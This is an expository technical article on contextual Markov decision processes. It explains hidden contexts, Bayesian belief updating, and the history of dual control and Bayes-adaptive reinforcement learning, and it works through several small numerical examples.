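# Contextual Markov decision processes: hidden context, belief over contexts, and why adaptive agents need memory

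## A Markov decision process with a hidden context

A contextual Markov decision process (contextual MDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step decision-making in which the environment's behaviour depends on a background quantity called the context. The context stays the same during each run but may differ between runs. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor formalised the model in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015) with a commercial website in mind. A visitor's age, location and device influence every click and do not change during the visit, but the site often knows none of them. The context could also be the unknown friction in a robot's joints or a patient's unknown response to a drug.

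When the context is hidden, the agent has to infer it from what happens, so it needs some memory of past events. The contextual Markov decision process belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to act from rewards.

### States, actions, rewards and episodes

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent and an environment that interact in discrete time steps. At each step, the agent sees the state s of the environment and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with transition probability p(s′ | s, a) and gives the agent a numerical reward r. The Markov assumption is that, given the current state and action, what happens next does not depend on anything earlier.

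A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. An episode is one run from an initial state to an end. If the number of steps is fixed in advance, that number is the horizon. The return is the sum of the rewards from the episode, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets the discount as an assumption that the interaction has probability 1 − γ of ending at each step. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps adds about 0.86 to the return. For a short episode of known length, one can set γ to 1 and add up the rewards.

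The agent aims to maximize expected return. In an ordinary MDP, a memoryless policy, which looks only at the current state (and perhaps the time step), can do this because, under the Markov assumption, older information would not help.

### The contextual model

Hallak and colleagues define a contextual MDP as a tuple (C, S, A, M), where C is the set of contexts, S the set of states and A the set of actions. The function M maps each context c to an MDP with states S and actions A, but with its own transition probabilities, rewards and initial state distribution. At the start of each episode, the environment chooses a context, either at random or in any other way, possibly adversarially. It then draws an initial state, and the agent acts in the chosen MDP until the episode ends. In their analysis, Hallak and colleagues let only the transition probabilities vary between contexts, which simplified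 the writing and, they judged, left the problem just as hard.

Most later work, including *MATE* (2026), adds a prior, a probability p(c) for each context, and seeks the policy with the highest expected return averaged over that prior. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) instead uses no prior and seeks the policy with the best worst-case result across the environments. This suits a conservation agency that has four conflicting expert models and no grounds for weighting them. It is also more pessimistic, because one unlikely but very bad environment can determine the whole policy.

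The definition doesn't specify whether the agent can see the context, and the literature uses the name for both cases. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) assumes the context is "fully observable and fixed over an episode", whereas *MATE* and Murphy mean a hidden one. The difference matters because an agent that sees the context can treat it as part of the state, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP. The agent still has to generalise from the contexts it has met to those it has not. With a few contexts and plenty of data, it could learn a separate policy for each.

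Many real problems fall in between. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the case of a patient whose medical history reveals part of the context, and of a self-driving car that knows its destination but has to infer some of the driving conditions. A robot trained in simulation is a further mixed case: the engineers can read off the simulated friction during training, and nobody can read it off once the robot is on a real floor. (The contextual bandit, despite its name, is a different problem. Its context is visible and changes at every step, and the agent's actions have no influence on it.)

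A second distinction is whether the context changes over time. In the standard model it is constant within an episode. *Adaptive Management of Migratory Birds Under Sea Level Rise* (Nicol, Buffet and colleagues, 2013) relaxes this assumption for shorebirds that feed on tidal mudflats between Siberia and Australia. The hidden context is a sea-level rise of 0, 1 or 2 metres, and each year it moves up one level with probability 0.05, so a change comes every twenty years on average. *Ada-Diffuser* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lets the context follow its own random process at every step, like the wind acting on a walking robot. Whether a context counts as constant depends partly on the timescale. For example, the friction in a robot's joint hardly changes during one grasp but increases over months of wear.

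The same model has several names. Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) call it a hidden-model MDP in *MOMDPs*, and Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) call it a latent MDP in *RL for Latent MDPs*. It is also called a multi-model, concurrent or multi-environment MDP. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013) describe a closely related model, the hidden-parameter MDP, in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*. Its context is a short vector of real numbers, such as the weight and length of a bat the agent must swing. These numbers affect the transitions but not the reward function. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs Transferable Model-based RL in a Handful of Trials* (2020) lets them affect the rewards as well.

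### Conversion to a partially observable problem

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose agent does not see the state. Instead, it receives an observation that depends on the state and may be noisy or incomplete. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, notes that the formalism also covers the case where two states give the same observation, so the agent cannot tell which one it is in from that observation alone.

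A contextual MDP with a hidden context and a prior is a POMDP of a special kind. Take as the full state the pair (s, c). The environment draws the initial pair by first drawing c from the prior and then s from that context's initial distribution. When the agent acts, the pair (s, c) moves to (s′, c′) with probability

p((s′, c′) | (s, c), a) = p_c(s′ | s, a) if c′ = c, and 0 otherwise.

The agent observes only the first element of the pair. *GEC* (2022) gives the conversion in this form for latent MDPs. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes the condition c′ = c in its definition of a contextual MDP, following *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021).

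If contexts differ in their rewards, the rewards are evidence about the context, and the agent must be able to use them. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022) therefore includes the last reward in the state, along with s and c. Otherwise, an agent in an environment with a single state would always observe the same thing and learn nothing about the context.

The conversion also shows that it matters little whether contexts differ in their transitions, in their rewards or only in where a larger system starts. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) cites a proof that these versions are equivalent, and uses the one with different starting states because it is technically the simplest. In the pair construction, a context is a starting point from which the system can never reach another context's states.

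Hallak and colleagues knew of this conversion but had two objections. Merging the context into the state produces one large transition matrix made up of unconnected blocks, and a separate matrix for each context is more compact. They also did not want to assume a distribution over contexts, as a POMDP usually does. The second objection no longer applies once a prior is available. The first concerns how the model is represented, and Chadès and colleagues addressed it by keeping the visible state separate from the hidden model. One of their test problems, on managing the threatened Gouldian finch in northern Australia, has 81 visible states and 2 candidate models, which makes 162 pairs. The manager always knows the visible state and is unsure only which of the two models is true, so a single probability expresses the uncertainty.

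A contextual MDP has much more structure than a general POMDP. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris emphasize that each episode is an ordinary MDP given the context, so it could be solved on its own, and that the hidden context has no dynamics, so the agent is inferring a fixed value.

### Why the observed state is not enough

Once the context is out of sight, the observed state loses the Markov property. Suppose the agent is in state s and takes action a. The probability of the next state s′, given everything the agent has seen so far in the episode (its history, h), is

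p(s′ | h, a) = Σ_c p(c | h) · p_c(s′ | s, a).

The factor p_c(s′ | s, a) depends only on the current state and action, while the weight p(c | h) depends on the agent's history. Two agents can therefore take the same action in the same state and face different next-state probabilities, because their histories point to different contexts. The distribution p(c | h) is the agent's belief. *MATE* gives the standard remedy, which is to restore the Markov property by treating the observed state and the belief together as the state.

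An MDP that averages the contexts is right about the first step of an episode but wrong about the rest, because it treats each transition as a fresh draw from the mixture when a single draw governs them all. Hallak and colleagues make the same point in terms of uncertain models, where settling one transition probability settles all the others. This coupling makes the history informative, since the agent can use a surprising transition in one state to learn about states it has not yet visited.

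A hidden context does not always hurt performance. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) shows that two contexts share an optimal memoryless policy unless there is a conflict state, which the agent can reach in both contexts but where the best actions differ. In the paper's three-state example, an action leads to a state with a reward of 10 in the first context. In the second, the same action leads to a different state and earns 1. In the third, it leads to the original state, but the reward there is now 1. No rule that maps states to actions can be right in all three contexts. Balancing a pole on a cart has no such conflict. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris varied the pole's mass and length and remarked that the best response stays the same, which is to push the cart left if the pole falls to the left.

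Benjamins and colleagues conclude from the existence of conflict states that only a policy with access to the context is guaranteed to be optimal. Their standard of optimality is strict because it requires the best possible return in every context. An informed policy, whose agent is told the context, achieves this. An agent that has to infer the context usually will not, and is more fairly judged by how far short it falls.

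A small POMDP that Spaan takes from earlier work shows how much memory can recover. It has two states that look identical and two actions. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and earns a reward of +1, while the other leaves it in place and earns −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that could see the state would collect a total discounted reward of 10. An agent that always repeats one action gets −8 at best, and one that tosses a coin at each step gets 0 on average. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two and collect 8 even if its first move is wrong. Unlike the hidden part of the state in this example, which changes with every successful move, a hidden context never changes, and the agent uses memory to accumulate evidence about it.

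### A ten-step example

One example is an environment with a single state, two actions and two equally likely contexts. In context A, the action "left" gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and "right" does so with probability 0.2. Otherwise the reward is 0. In context B, the two probabilities are swapped. An episode lasts ten steps, without discounting.

A memoryless policy cannot tell which context it is in. Contexts A and B are equally likely, so every action has an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which gives an expected total of 5.0 over ten steps. Randomising or following a timetable, such as "left for five steps, then right", does not improve this. The informed policy picks the better action every time, so its expected total is 10 × 0.8 = 8.0.

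An agent with memory can do better than 5.0 because the rewards are evidence. If "left" pays, that speaks for A, and so does a "right" that fails to pay. The two opposite outcomes speak for B. In each case the outcome is four times as probable under one context as under the other (0.8 against 0.2). Bayes' rule, which Kwon and colleagues write out for the general latent MDP, multiplies the belief in each context by the probability of what has just happened and rescales the results to add up to 1. In this example every outcome therefore multiplies or divides the odds of A against B by 4. Let d be the number of outcomes so far that spoke for A minus the number that spoke for B. Then

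belief in A = 4^d / (1 + 4^d),

which is 0.5 at d = 0, 0.8 at d = 1, 0.94 at d = 2 and 0.985 at d = 3. One whole number holds everything of value in the history.

When the context is hidden, the process loses the Markov property because the probability of a reward depends on past rewards, even when the state and action are the same. Before the first step, "left" gives a reward with probability 0.5. After one rewarded "left", the probability that the next "left" is rewarded is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After one unrewarded "left", it is 0.32.

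The sensible policy goes left when d is positive, right when d is negative, and picks either with equal probability when d is zero. Its expected return is the same in both contexts by symmetry, so we can assume the context is A. Each outcome is then evidence for A with probability 0.8, whichever action the agent took. After n outcomes, the agent picks the better action with probability q = P(d > 0) + ½ P(d = 0), which can be calculated from the binomial distribution. Its expected reward at the next step is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

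| Step | Outcomes seen so far | Probability of the better action | Expected reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.5000 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 0.800 | 0.6800 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 and 4 | 0.896 | 0.7376 |
| 6 and 7 | 5 and 6 | 0.942 | 0.7652 |
| 8 and 9 | 7 and 8 | 0.967 | 0.7800 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.980 | 0.7883 |

The total is 0.5000 + 2 × (0.6800 + 0.7376 + 0.7652 + 0.7800) + 0.7883 = 7.21. Each value in parentheses counts for two steps because an even-numbered outcome can at most turn a lead into a tie. A coin toss after a tie is right exactly as often as the old lead would have been.

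Both actions give equally strong evidence about the context, so the agent never learns more by taking the less promising one. The policy that follows the lead is therefore Bayes-optimal, meaning that no policy without access to the context has a higher expected return under the prior. It earns 7.21 in both A and B, so it also has the highest worst-case return of any such policy.

An agent with full memory recovers about three quarters of the gap between 5.0 and 8.0. An agent that remembers only its latest action and reward, and acts on that evidence alone, recovers more than half, with an expected total of 0.5 + 9 × 0.68 = 6.62. Even with full memory, the agent falls 0.79 short of the informed policy because it has to find out which context it is in. Most of this loss comes in the first three steps, and it would never exceed 0.84 however long the episode lasted. But the loss recurs in every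 episode, since each one brings a new context. Hallak and colleagues therefore observe that the shortfall against an agent that knows everything must grow in proportion to the number of episodes, however well the learner knows the individual contexts.

The running difference works only because the context stays fixed throughout an episode. If the context could change partway through, the agent would have to give old outcomes less weight than recent ones and keep track of their order.

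The example also lets the agent learn about the context without giving up any reward. Suppose instead that "right" is rewarded with probability 0.55 in both contexts and therefore reveals nothing. Since "left" initially has an expected reward of 0.5, an agent that always takes the action with the higher immediate expectation goes right ten times and expects 5.5 in total. An agent could instead try "left" once, stay with it if it is rewarded, and otherwise switch to "right" for good. Its expected reward is 0.05 lower on the first step, but its expected total is higher, at 0.5 + ½ × 9 × 0.68 + ½ × 9 × 0.55 = 6.04. With more than one state the choice is harder still because, as Hallak and colleagues warn, the action that best tells two contexts apart now may take the agent into a region where they look alike.

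## 1959 to 1973: the belief becomes part of the state

Control engineers faced hidden contexts in the 1950s, when they designed autopilots for high-performance aircraft. These aircraft fly in a wide range of conditions, and a controller with fixed settings works well in only a small part of that range. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the interest in adaptive controllers to this problem. One early design, the MIT rule of 1958, compared a system's output with a reference output and kept shifting a control parameter in the direction that reduced the error. It held a single estimate of the right setting, with no measure of its uncertainty. Engineers soon found that the rule could make a system unstable, especially if there was a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter.

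### Bellman and Kalaba's information pattern

In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes* (1959), Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, ranked control problems by how much the controller knows. In a deterministic process, every decision has a known effect. In a stochastic process, the effects are random but the controller knows their probabilities. In what they called an adaptive process, the probabilities are fixed but the controller doesn't know them. They also assumed that the controller can see the physical state of the system, so their adaptive process is essentially a contextual MDP with the unknown probabilities as the hidden context.

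Bellman and Kalaba enlarged the state to include both the physical state and an "information pattern", the controller's current estimate of the unknown distribution. After each decision, the controller observes the new physical state and revises its estimate by a fixed rule. With the state defined this way, they could apply dynamic programming, which solves a multi-step problem backwards from its last step. It relies on Bellman's principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state it led to.

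The difficulty was that a value function on this enlarged state takes a whole probability distribution as its input, and no computer could store a table of such a function. Bellman and Kalaba gave an example in which the distribution shrinks to two whole numbers. A quantity u changes according to

u_{n+1} = a·u_n + r_n + v_n,

where v_n is the controller's action, within fixed limits, and r_n is a random disturbance that equals 1 with an unknown probability p and 0 otherwise. The controller tries to keep u close to zero. After m ones and n zeros, its belief about p is proportional to the prior times pᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ. It therefore needs only u, m and n. If every value of p was equally likely at first, the probability that the next disturbance is a 1 is (m + 1)/(m + n + 2), so three ones and one zero give 2/3. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, because it keeps everything in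 the data that bears on the unknown quantity. The lead d in the ten-step example is another one.

The contexts in that example differ in their rewards, a case RAND also studied. *Some aspects of adaptive control processes* (Kalaba, 1959) includes a system whose controller only partly knows its objective.

### Feldbaum's dual control

In Moscow, A. A. Feldbaum reached the same problem by studying the effects of actions. An action on a poorly known system changes the system's state and also produces evidence about the system. *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) introduced the term "dual control" for this double effect, and the second part of the series derived the optimal algorithm in general form. *On a class of dual control learning systems* (Feldbaum, 1964) described dual control as combining trial actions "of a cognitive nature" with directive actions that bring the system to the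 required state. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that machine learning researchers now discuss the conflict between these two kinds of action as exploration versus exploitation.

A small example from the Swedish control theorist Karl Johan Åström shows what goes wrong without dual control. Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, considered a system with output y and control u,

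y(t+1) = −a·y(t) + b·u(t) + noise,

in which the controller tries to hold y at zero. If it knew a and b, it would choose u = (a/b)·y, which cancels everything except the noise. A certainty-equivalence controller puts its estimates â and b̂ into this formula as if they were exact. When b̂ is close to zero, it produces enormous control signals.

A cautious controller minimises the expected squared output at the next step, which gives

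u = (â·b̂ + p_ab) / (b̂² + p_bb) · y.

Here p_bb is the variance of the estimate of b, and p_ab is the covariance of the two estimates. A large variance makes the control signal small, which prevents the enormous signals. But a small signal has little effect on the output, so the controller learns little about b. The estimate gets worse, and the signal shrinks further. Åström called this the turn-off effect, because the control can stay at zero for long periods.

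Neither controller accounts for how its present action will affect the information it has later. A dual controller does, since it minimises the expected loss over the whole run. In Åström's simulations, it avoided both the turn-off effect and the enormous signals. But it required far too much computation for any practical problem of reasonable size, and even an approximate version took 45 seconds on a UNIVAC 1108, a mainframe of the time. Meanwhile, certainty-equivalence controllers, which never choose actions to gain information, had run successfully in paper mills, on an ore crusher and as a supertanker's autopilot. Ordinary operation evidently gave them enough information in those cases.

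### The belief by Bayes' rule

Bellman and Kalaba assumed that the physical state is observed, but in many systems part of it is hidden. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, treated this more general problem. Spaan credits that paper, along with work by Stratonovich (1960) and Dynkin (1965), with replacing the history by a probability distribution over the hidden states, which Åström later named the hyperstate. Åström handles unknown constants within the same framework by adding them to the state as variables θ with the equation θ(t+1) = θ(t). This is the same condition as c′ = c, which is used to convert a contextual MDP to a POMDP.

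For a contextual MDP, the belief follows from Bayes' rule. Let the history at time t be h_t = (s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, …, s_t), and let p_c(s′, r | s, a) be the probability in context c that action a in state s leads to state s′ and reward r. The agent chooses action a with probability π(a | h). In context c, the history then has probability

p(h_t | c) = p_c(s₀) · Π_i π(a_i | h_i) · p_c(s_{i+1}, r_i | s_i, a_i),

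where the product Π runs over the steps i = 0 to t − 1. By Bayes' rule,

p(c | h_t) = p(c) · p(h_t | c) / Σ_{c′} p(c′) · p(h_t | c′).

The agent's own action probabilities π(a_i | h_i) are the same in every context. They multiply the numerator and each term of the denominator equally, so they cancel. This leaves

p(c | h_t) ∝ p(c) · p_c(s₀) · Π_i p_c(s_{i+1}, r_i | s_i, a_i).

The belief in a context is thus proportional to its prior times the likelihood of everything the environment has done. *MATE* derives this for the case where the initial state does not depend on the context, so p_c(s₀) cancels too.

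The derivation needs two conditions. First, each context must be a true MDP, so that the next state and reward depend only on the context, the current state and the action. Second, the agent must choose its actions from its history alone. The second condition holds for an agent's own actions but can fail for someone else's. In the ten-step example, suppose a learner watches a demonstrator who already knows the context. The demonstrator's first "left" proves that the context is A, whether or not it earns a reward. The demonstrator's action probabilities differ between contexts, so they do not cancel, and a learner that left them out would ignore its best evidence.

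The agent also has to record its actions. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, point out that a belief computed from the observations alone depends on the policy, while one that also conditions on past actions does not. In the ten-step example, an observer might see a first reward of 1 but not the action. If the agent chose by tossing a coin, the reward reveals nothing about the context. If the observer knows that the agent always starts with "left", the same reward gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of A.

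The order of the transitions doesn't matter either, since a product has the same value in any order. Two agents that have seen the same transitions equally often hold the same belief, so a count of each kind of transition can replace the full record. Each transition (s, a, r, s′) must stay intact, though, because a reward of 1 means opposite things after "left" and after "right". The agent also needs the current state to choose its next action. *MATE* bases the design of an agent's memory on this invariance to order.

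### Updating the belief one step at a time

An agent doesn't have to recompute the whole product after every step. The belief b_t already contains all the earlier factors, so only the newest one is missing:

b_{t+1}(c) = b_t(c) · p_c(s_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t) / Σ_{c′} b_t(c′) · p_{c′}(s_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t).

The denominator is the probability the agent assigned to this outcome before it happened. The starting belief b₀(c) is proportional to p(c) · p_c(s₀), as in Kwon and colleagues' version, because the first state may be evidence of the context. In the ten-step example, the belief update multiplies or divides the odds by 4.

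The update for a general POMDP has an extra step, in which the agent accounts for possible changes in the hidden state. Spaan illustrates it with a robot in a circular corridor of 26 positions and three identical doors. The robot's sensor is right 90 per cent of the time, and a "forward" command moves it three, four or five positions. After two moves and two door sightings, the robot has a good idea of where it is. After a third move its belief spreads out again, because it doesn't know exactly how far it went and seeing plain corridor does little to narrow down its position. In a contextual MDP the context stays fixed, so only new evidence can change the belief.

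This also affects how an agent recovers from a wrong prior. In the ten-step example, the posterior odds are the prior odds times the evidence, 4^d. An agent that starts at 64 to 1 against the true context therefore needs a lead of three outcomes to get back to even odds, and an agent that gave the true context a prior of zero never recovers. Kara and Yüksel study when a wrong starting belief corrects itself in POMDPs. One of their guarantees applies when the hidden state changes randomly enough that its starting point stops mattering. A constant context never changes, so the correction has to come entirely from what the agent observes.

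### Why the state and the belief are enough

The belief is a good summary of the past if an agent that keeps only the current state s and belief b can do as well as one that remembers everything. Let V_k(h) be the highest expected return an agent can earn in the k steps remaining after history h. The proof works backwards from the end of the episode to show that V_k(h) depends on h only through s and b.

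With no steps left, the value is 0 for every history, so the claim holds for k = 0. Suppose that it holds for k − 1 steps. If the agent now takes action a, the next reward and state have probability

p(r, s′ | h, a) = Σ_c b(c) · p_c(s′, r | s, a).

The right-hand side contains s, b and a, but nothing else from the history. By the one-step update, the next belief b′ depends only on b and the new transition. By assumption, the value of the remaining k − 1 steps depends only on s′ and b′. The expected return of each action is therefore a function of s and b, and so is the highest of these returns. This proves the claim for k steps and, by induction, for any finite horizon.

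Two agents with different pasts but the same state and belief thus face the same future and can act alike without loss. The pair (s, b) is the augmented state, in which the problem is an ordinary MDP. Its optimal value satisfies the Bellman equation

V_k(s, b) = max_a Σ_{r, s′} p(r, s′ | s, b, a) · [r + γ·V_{k−1}(s′, b′)], with V₀ = 0.

The expression in brackets includes both of Feldbaum's effects of an action. The term r is the immediate reward, and V_{k−1}(s′, b′) is the reward the agent can earn later, which depends on the state the action leads to and on what the agent learns in the process.

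In the ten-step example, with two steps remaining and a belief of 0.5, "left" gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability and moves the belief to 0.8 or 0.2. At either belief, the better action has an expected reward of 0.68 on the last step, so the value is 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18.

Kara and Yüksel describe the sufficiency of the belief as a standard result for finite horizons and for a large class of discounted problems with an infinite horizon. The proof assumes that the agent knows the prior and each context's dynamics, and that it maximises an expected sum of rewards. With a different goal, the current state and belief may not be enough. For instance, an agent that wants the best chance of collecting at least seven rewards in ten steps also has to remember how many it has collected.

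### The shape of the value function

Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, showed that the Bellman equation can be solved with a finite number of calculations, even though the belief can take infinitely many values when there are only two contexts. This works because, with finitely many steps left, the optimal value is a piecewise linear and convex function of the belief. Its graph is made of straight pieces and bends upwards where they meet.

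If the numbers of actions, outcomes and steps are finite, the optimal value is a piecewise linear and convex function of the belief, because it is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, one for each complete plan. A complete plan fixes the first action and then a further action for every possible sequence of outcomes. In each context c, a plan has an expected return W(c), which doesn't depend on what the agent believes. Under belief b, its expected return is Σ_c b(c)·W(c). The graph of this return is a straight line with two contexts, and a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent with more. The optimal value at each belief is the highest return that any plan achieves there. A contextual MDP has one such optimal value function for each observed state.

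With two steps left, the ten-step example has eight plans. Four of them are best at some belief:

| Plan | Return in A | Return in B | Best when the belief in A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right twice | 0.40 | 1.60 | below 0.2 |
| Right, then left if unrewarded | 0.88 | 1.48 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Left, then right if unrewarded | 1.48 | 0.88 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Left twice | 1.60 | 0.40 | above 0.8 |

The value is 1.60 at either end, where the agent is certain of the context, and falls to 1.18 in the middle. With ten steps left there are 2¹⁰²³ plans, but only 20 of them are best at any belief. An algorithm can therefore work backwards from the last step and keep only the lines that are highest at some belief. Smallwood and Sondik outlined a method of this kind for any finite horizon and tried it on a machine-maintenance problem. The number of lines kept depends on the problem and can become unmanageable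 in harder cases.

Their model differs from a contextual MDP in that the controller does not observe its rewards. *Sondik, et al., 1973* (2016), a set of notes on the paper, describes the extension to observed rewards as straightforward. The reward is then treated as part of the observation. The convex shape had already come up in Åström's sequel to the 1965 paper, *Optimal control of Markov processes with incomplete state-information. II* (1969), whose subtitle is "the convexity of the loss-function".

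Convexity explains why free information can't hurt the agent. Suppose that it is about to receive a signal before it acts. The signal will move its belief from b to one of several new beliefs b₁, b₂ and so on, with probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on. These new beliefs average out to the old one, Σ_i w_i·b_i = b, because an agent that expected its belief to rise on average should have raised it already. For a convex function, the average of the values is at least the value of the average:

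Σ_i w_i·V(b_i) ≥ V(b).

The left side is the expected value with the signal and the right side is the value without it. The difference is the value of the information, which is therefore never negative. (The agent could always ignore the signal, which leads to the same conclusion.)

However, information has value only if it might change what the agent does. With one step left and a belief of 0.5, seeing one free outcome before acting raises the expected reward from 0.50 to 0.68. At a belief of 0.9, seeing an outcome moves the belief to either 0.97 or 0.69. The agent goes left in both cases, as it would have done anyway, so its expected reward stays at 0.74.

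The inequality assumes that the agent has a correct model and gives up no reward to get the signal. If getting the signal takes a step, the agent can lose more reward on that step than it gains from the signal.

### When an inspection pays

Maintenance problems often involve this trade-off. Spaan notes that someone has to stop a machine to inspect one of its parts, and close a bridge to inspect it. We can add the same trade-off to the ten-step example with a third action, "inspect", which takes one step, earns no reward and reveals the context with certainty.

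An agent that inspects first earns nothing on the first step and 0.8 on each later step, so its expected return over H steps is 0.8(H − 1). An agent that never inspects and follows the lead, as before, earns an expected 0.2 + 0.6q on each step, where q is the probability of picking the better action. The expected totals are as follows.

| Horizon | Inspect first | Never inspect | Gain from inspecting |
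|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8000 | 1.1800 | −0.3800 |
| 5 | 3.2000 | 3.3352 | −0.1352 |
| 10 | 7.2000 | 7.2139 | −0.0139 |
| 11 | 8.0000 | 8.0022 | −0.0022 |
| 12 | 8.8000 | 8.7952 | +0.0048 |
| 20 | 15.2000 | 15.1707 | +0.0293 |

Inspecting earns more than never inspecting when the horizon is at least twelve steps. Compared with the informed policy, which earns 0.8 on every step, the agent that inspects loses exactly 0.8, once. The agent that never inspects loses 0.6(1 − q) on each step, which adds up to 0.7978 after eleven steps and 0.8048 after twelve. This total approaches 5/6, or about 0.833, as the horizon grows, so the gain from inspecting never exceeds 0.034.

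Starting with "left" or "right" and saving the inspection for a later tie doesn't help the agent. With a horizon of twelve, the next tie can come only when ten or fewer steps remain, which is too late for an inspection to be worthwhile. Longer horizons can't reduce the loss of an agent that starts this way, because its expected reward on any step is never higher than the informed policy's. Its loss is therefore at least 0.8048 for every horizon of twelve or more, and inspecting at once is Bayes-optimal. Åström's cautious controller looks only one step ahead, so its counterpart here would not inspect at any horizon.

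With twelve steps left, inspecting is best only if the belief in A is between about 0.495 and 0.505. Even in a very long episode, an agent with a belief above 0.534 or below 0.466 does better by acting at once, because the ordinary rewards will soon show whether the context is A, with less reward lost than by inspecting. A single outcome moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2, well outside this range.

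In this example, the beliefs that justify an inspection form a single interval. The return from inspecting first is the same at every belief, and the return from acting without inspecting is a convex function of the belief, so it can fall below that constant on only one interval. *Optimal Stopping in a Partially Observable Markov Process with Costly Information*, published in 1980, considers an agent that decides when to stop and can buy information at each stage. In that problem, the beliefs at which buying is optimal need not form a convex set, so it may be best to buy information at two beliefs but not at one between them.

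## 1963 to 2012: unknown dynamics as the context

Bellman and Kalaba's worked example had a single unknown probability. In a general MDP every transition probability may be unknown, and the context is then the whole transition table, whose entry θ(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (Silver, 1963) puts a prior on such tables in two ways. Either the true table comes from a short list of known tables, or its probabilities are random variables. Silver's decision makers mostly watch a process they don't control and choose whether to pay for more observations.

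In the general problem, the agent also chooses the actions. Guez, Silver and Dayan's 2012 paper, *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, follows J. J. Martin's 1967 book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* and Michael Duff's 2002 thesis *Optimal learning* on this problem. Duff called the model a Bayes-adaptive MDP, which is still its usual name.

### Learning by counting

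Suppose that action a in state s can lead to k different states, with unknown probabilities θ₁, …, θ_k that add up to 1. A Dirichlet prior has k positive parameters α₁, …, α_k and a density proportional to

θ₁^(α₁−1) · θ₂^(α₂−1) · … · θ_k^(α_k−1).

If every α is 1, all sets of probabilities are equally likely. Suppose the agent then takes the action several times and reaches state i on n_i of them. The likelihood of these outcomes is the product of the θ_i^(n_i), so multiplying it by the prior only changes the exponents. The posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters α_i + n_i. Statisticians call a prior with this property conjugate. Each Bayesian update adds 1 to a single number, and the probability that the next outcome is i is

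(α_i + n_i) / Σ_j (α_j + n_j).

Bellman and Kalaba's (m + 1)/(m + n + 2) is the case with two outcomes and both parameters equal to 1.

The parameters work like imaginary earlier observations. In one of Silver's examples, an analyst expects four outcomes to have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and states a variance for each. The best-fitting parameters are 5, 9, 14 and 19, equivalent to 47 observations. Once the expected probabilities are fixed, only the parameters' total can vary. That total sets the overall confidence, so an analyst can't give each probability its own variance. Silver looked for a richer prior that was as easy to update and did not find one.

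For a full table, the standard model gives each state-action pair its own Dirichlet prior, independent of the others, and assumes that the agent knows the rewards. The posterior then also splits into one Dirichlet distribution per pair. The belief is a table of counts φ(s, a, s′), which includes the prior parameters, and the augmented state is (s, φ). As *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, sets out, action a moves the agent from (s, φ) to s′ with probability φ(s, a, s′) / Σ_{s″} φ(s, a, s″) and adds 1 to φ(s, a, s′). The Bellman equation becomes

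V_k(s, φ) = max_a [R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} φ(s, a, s′) / Σ_{s″} φ(s, a, s″) · V_{k−1}(s′, φ′)],

where φ′ is φ after that addition. The agent doesn't know the true table, but it knows the probability of every change in its own counts, so in principle it can solve this equation.

### The growth of the augmented state

Duff and Barto's *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* illustrates the model with two states and two actions. Each action either keeps the agent where it is or moves it to the other state. If all counts start at 1, the agent at first assigns a probability of 1/2 to staying when it takes a given action in a given state. This probability rises to 2/3 after one stay and 3/4 after two.

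The example has four state-action pairs with two possible next states each, which makes eight counts. Every step adds 1 to one of them. After 20 steps the number of ways to divide the 20 additions among the eight counts is

27! / (7! · 20!) = 888,030.

This is an upper bound, because many of these divisions don't correspond to any path. For example, moves from state 1 to state 2 have to alternate with moves back, so their totals can differ by at most one. From a known starting state, 128,094 count vectors are possible. That is far fewer than the 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) histories of actions and states, because the counts ignore order.

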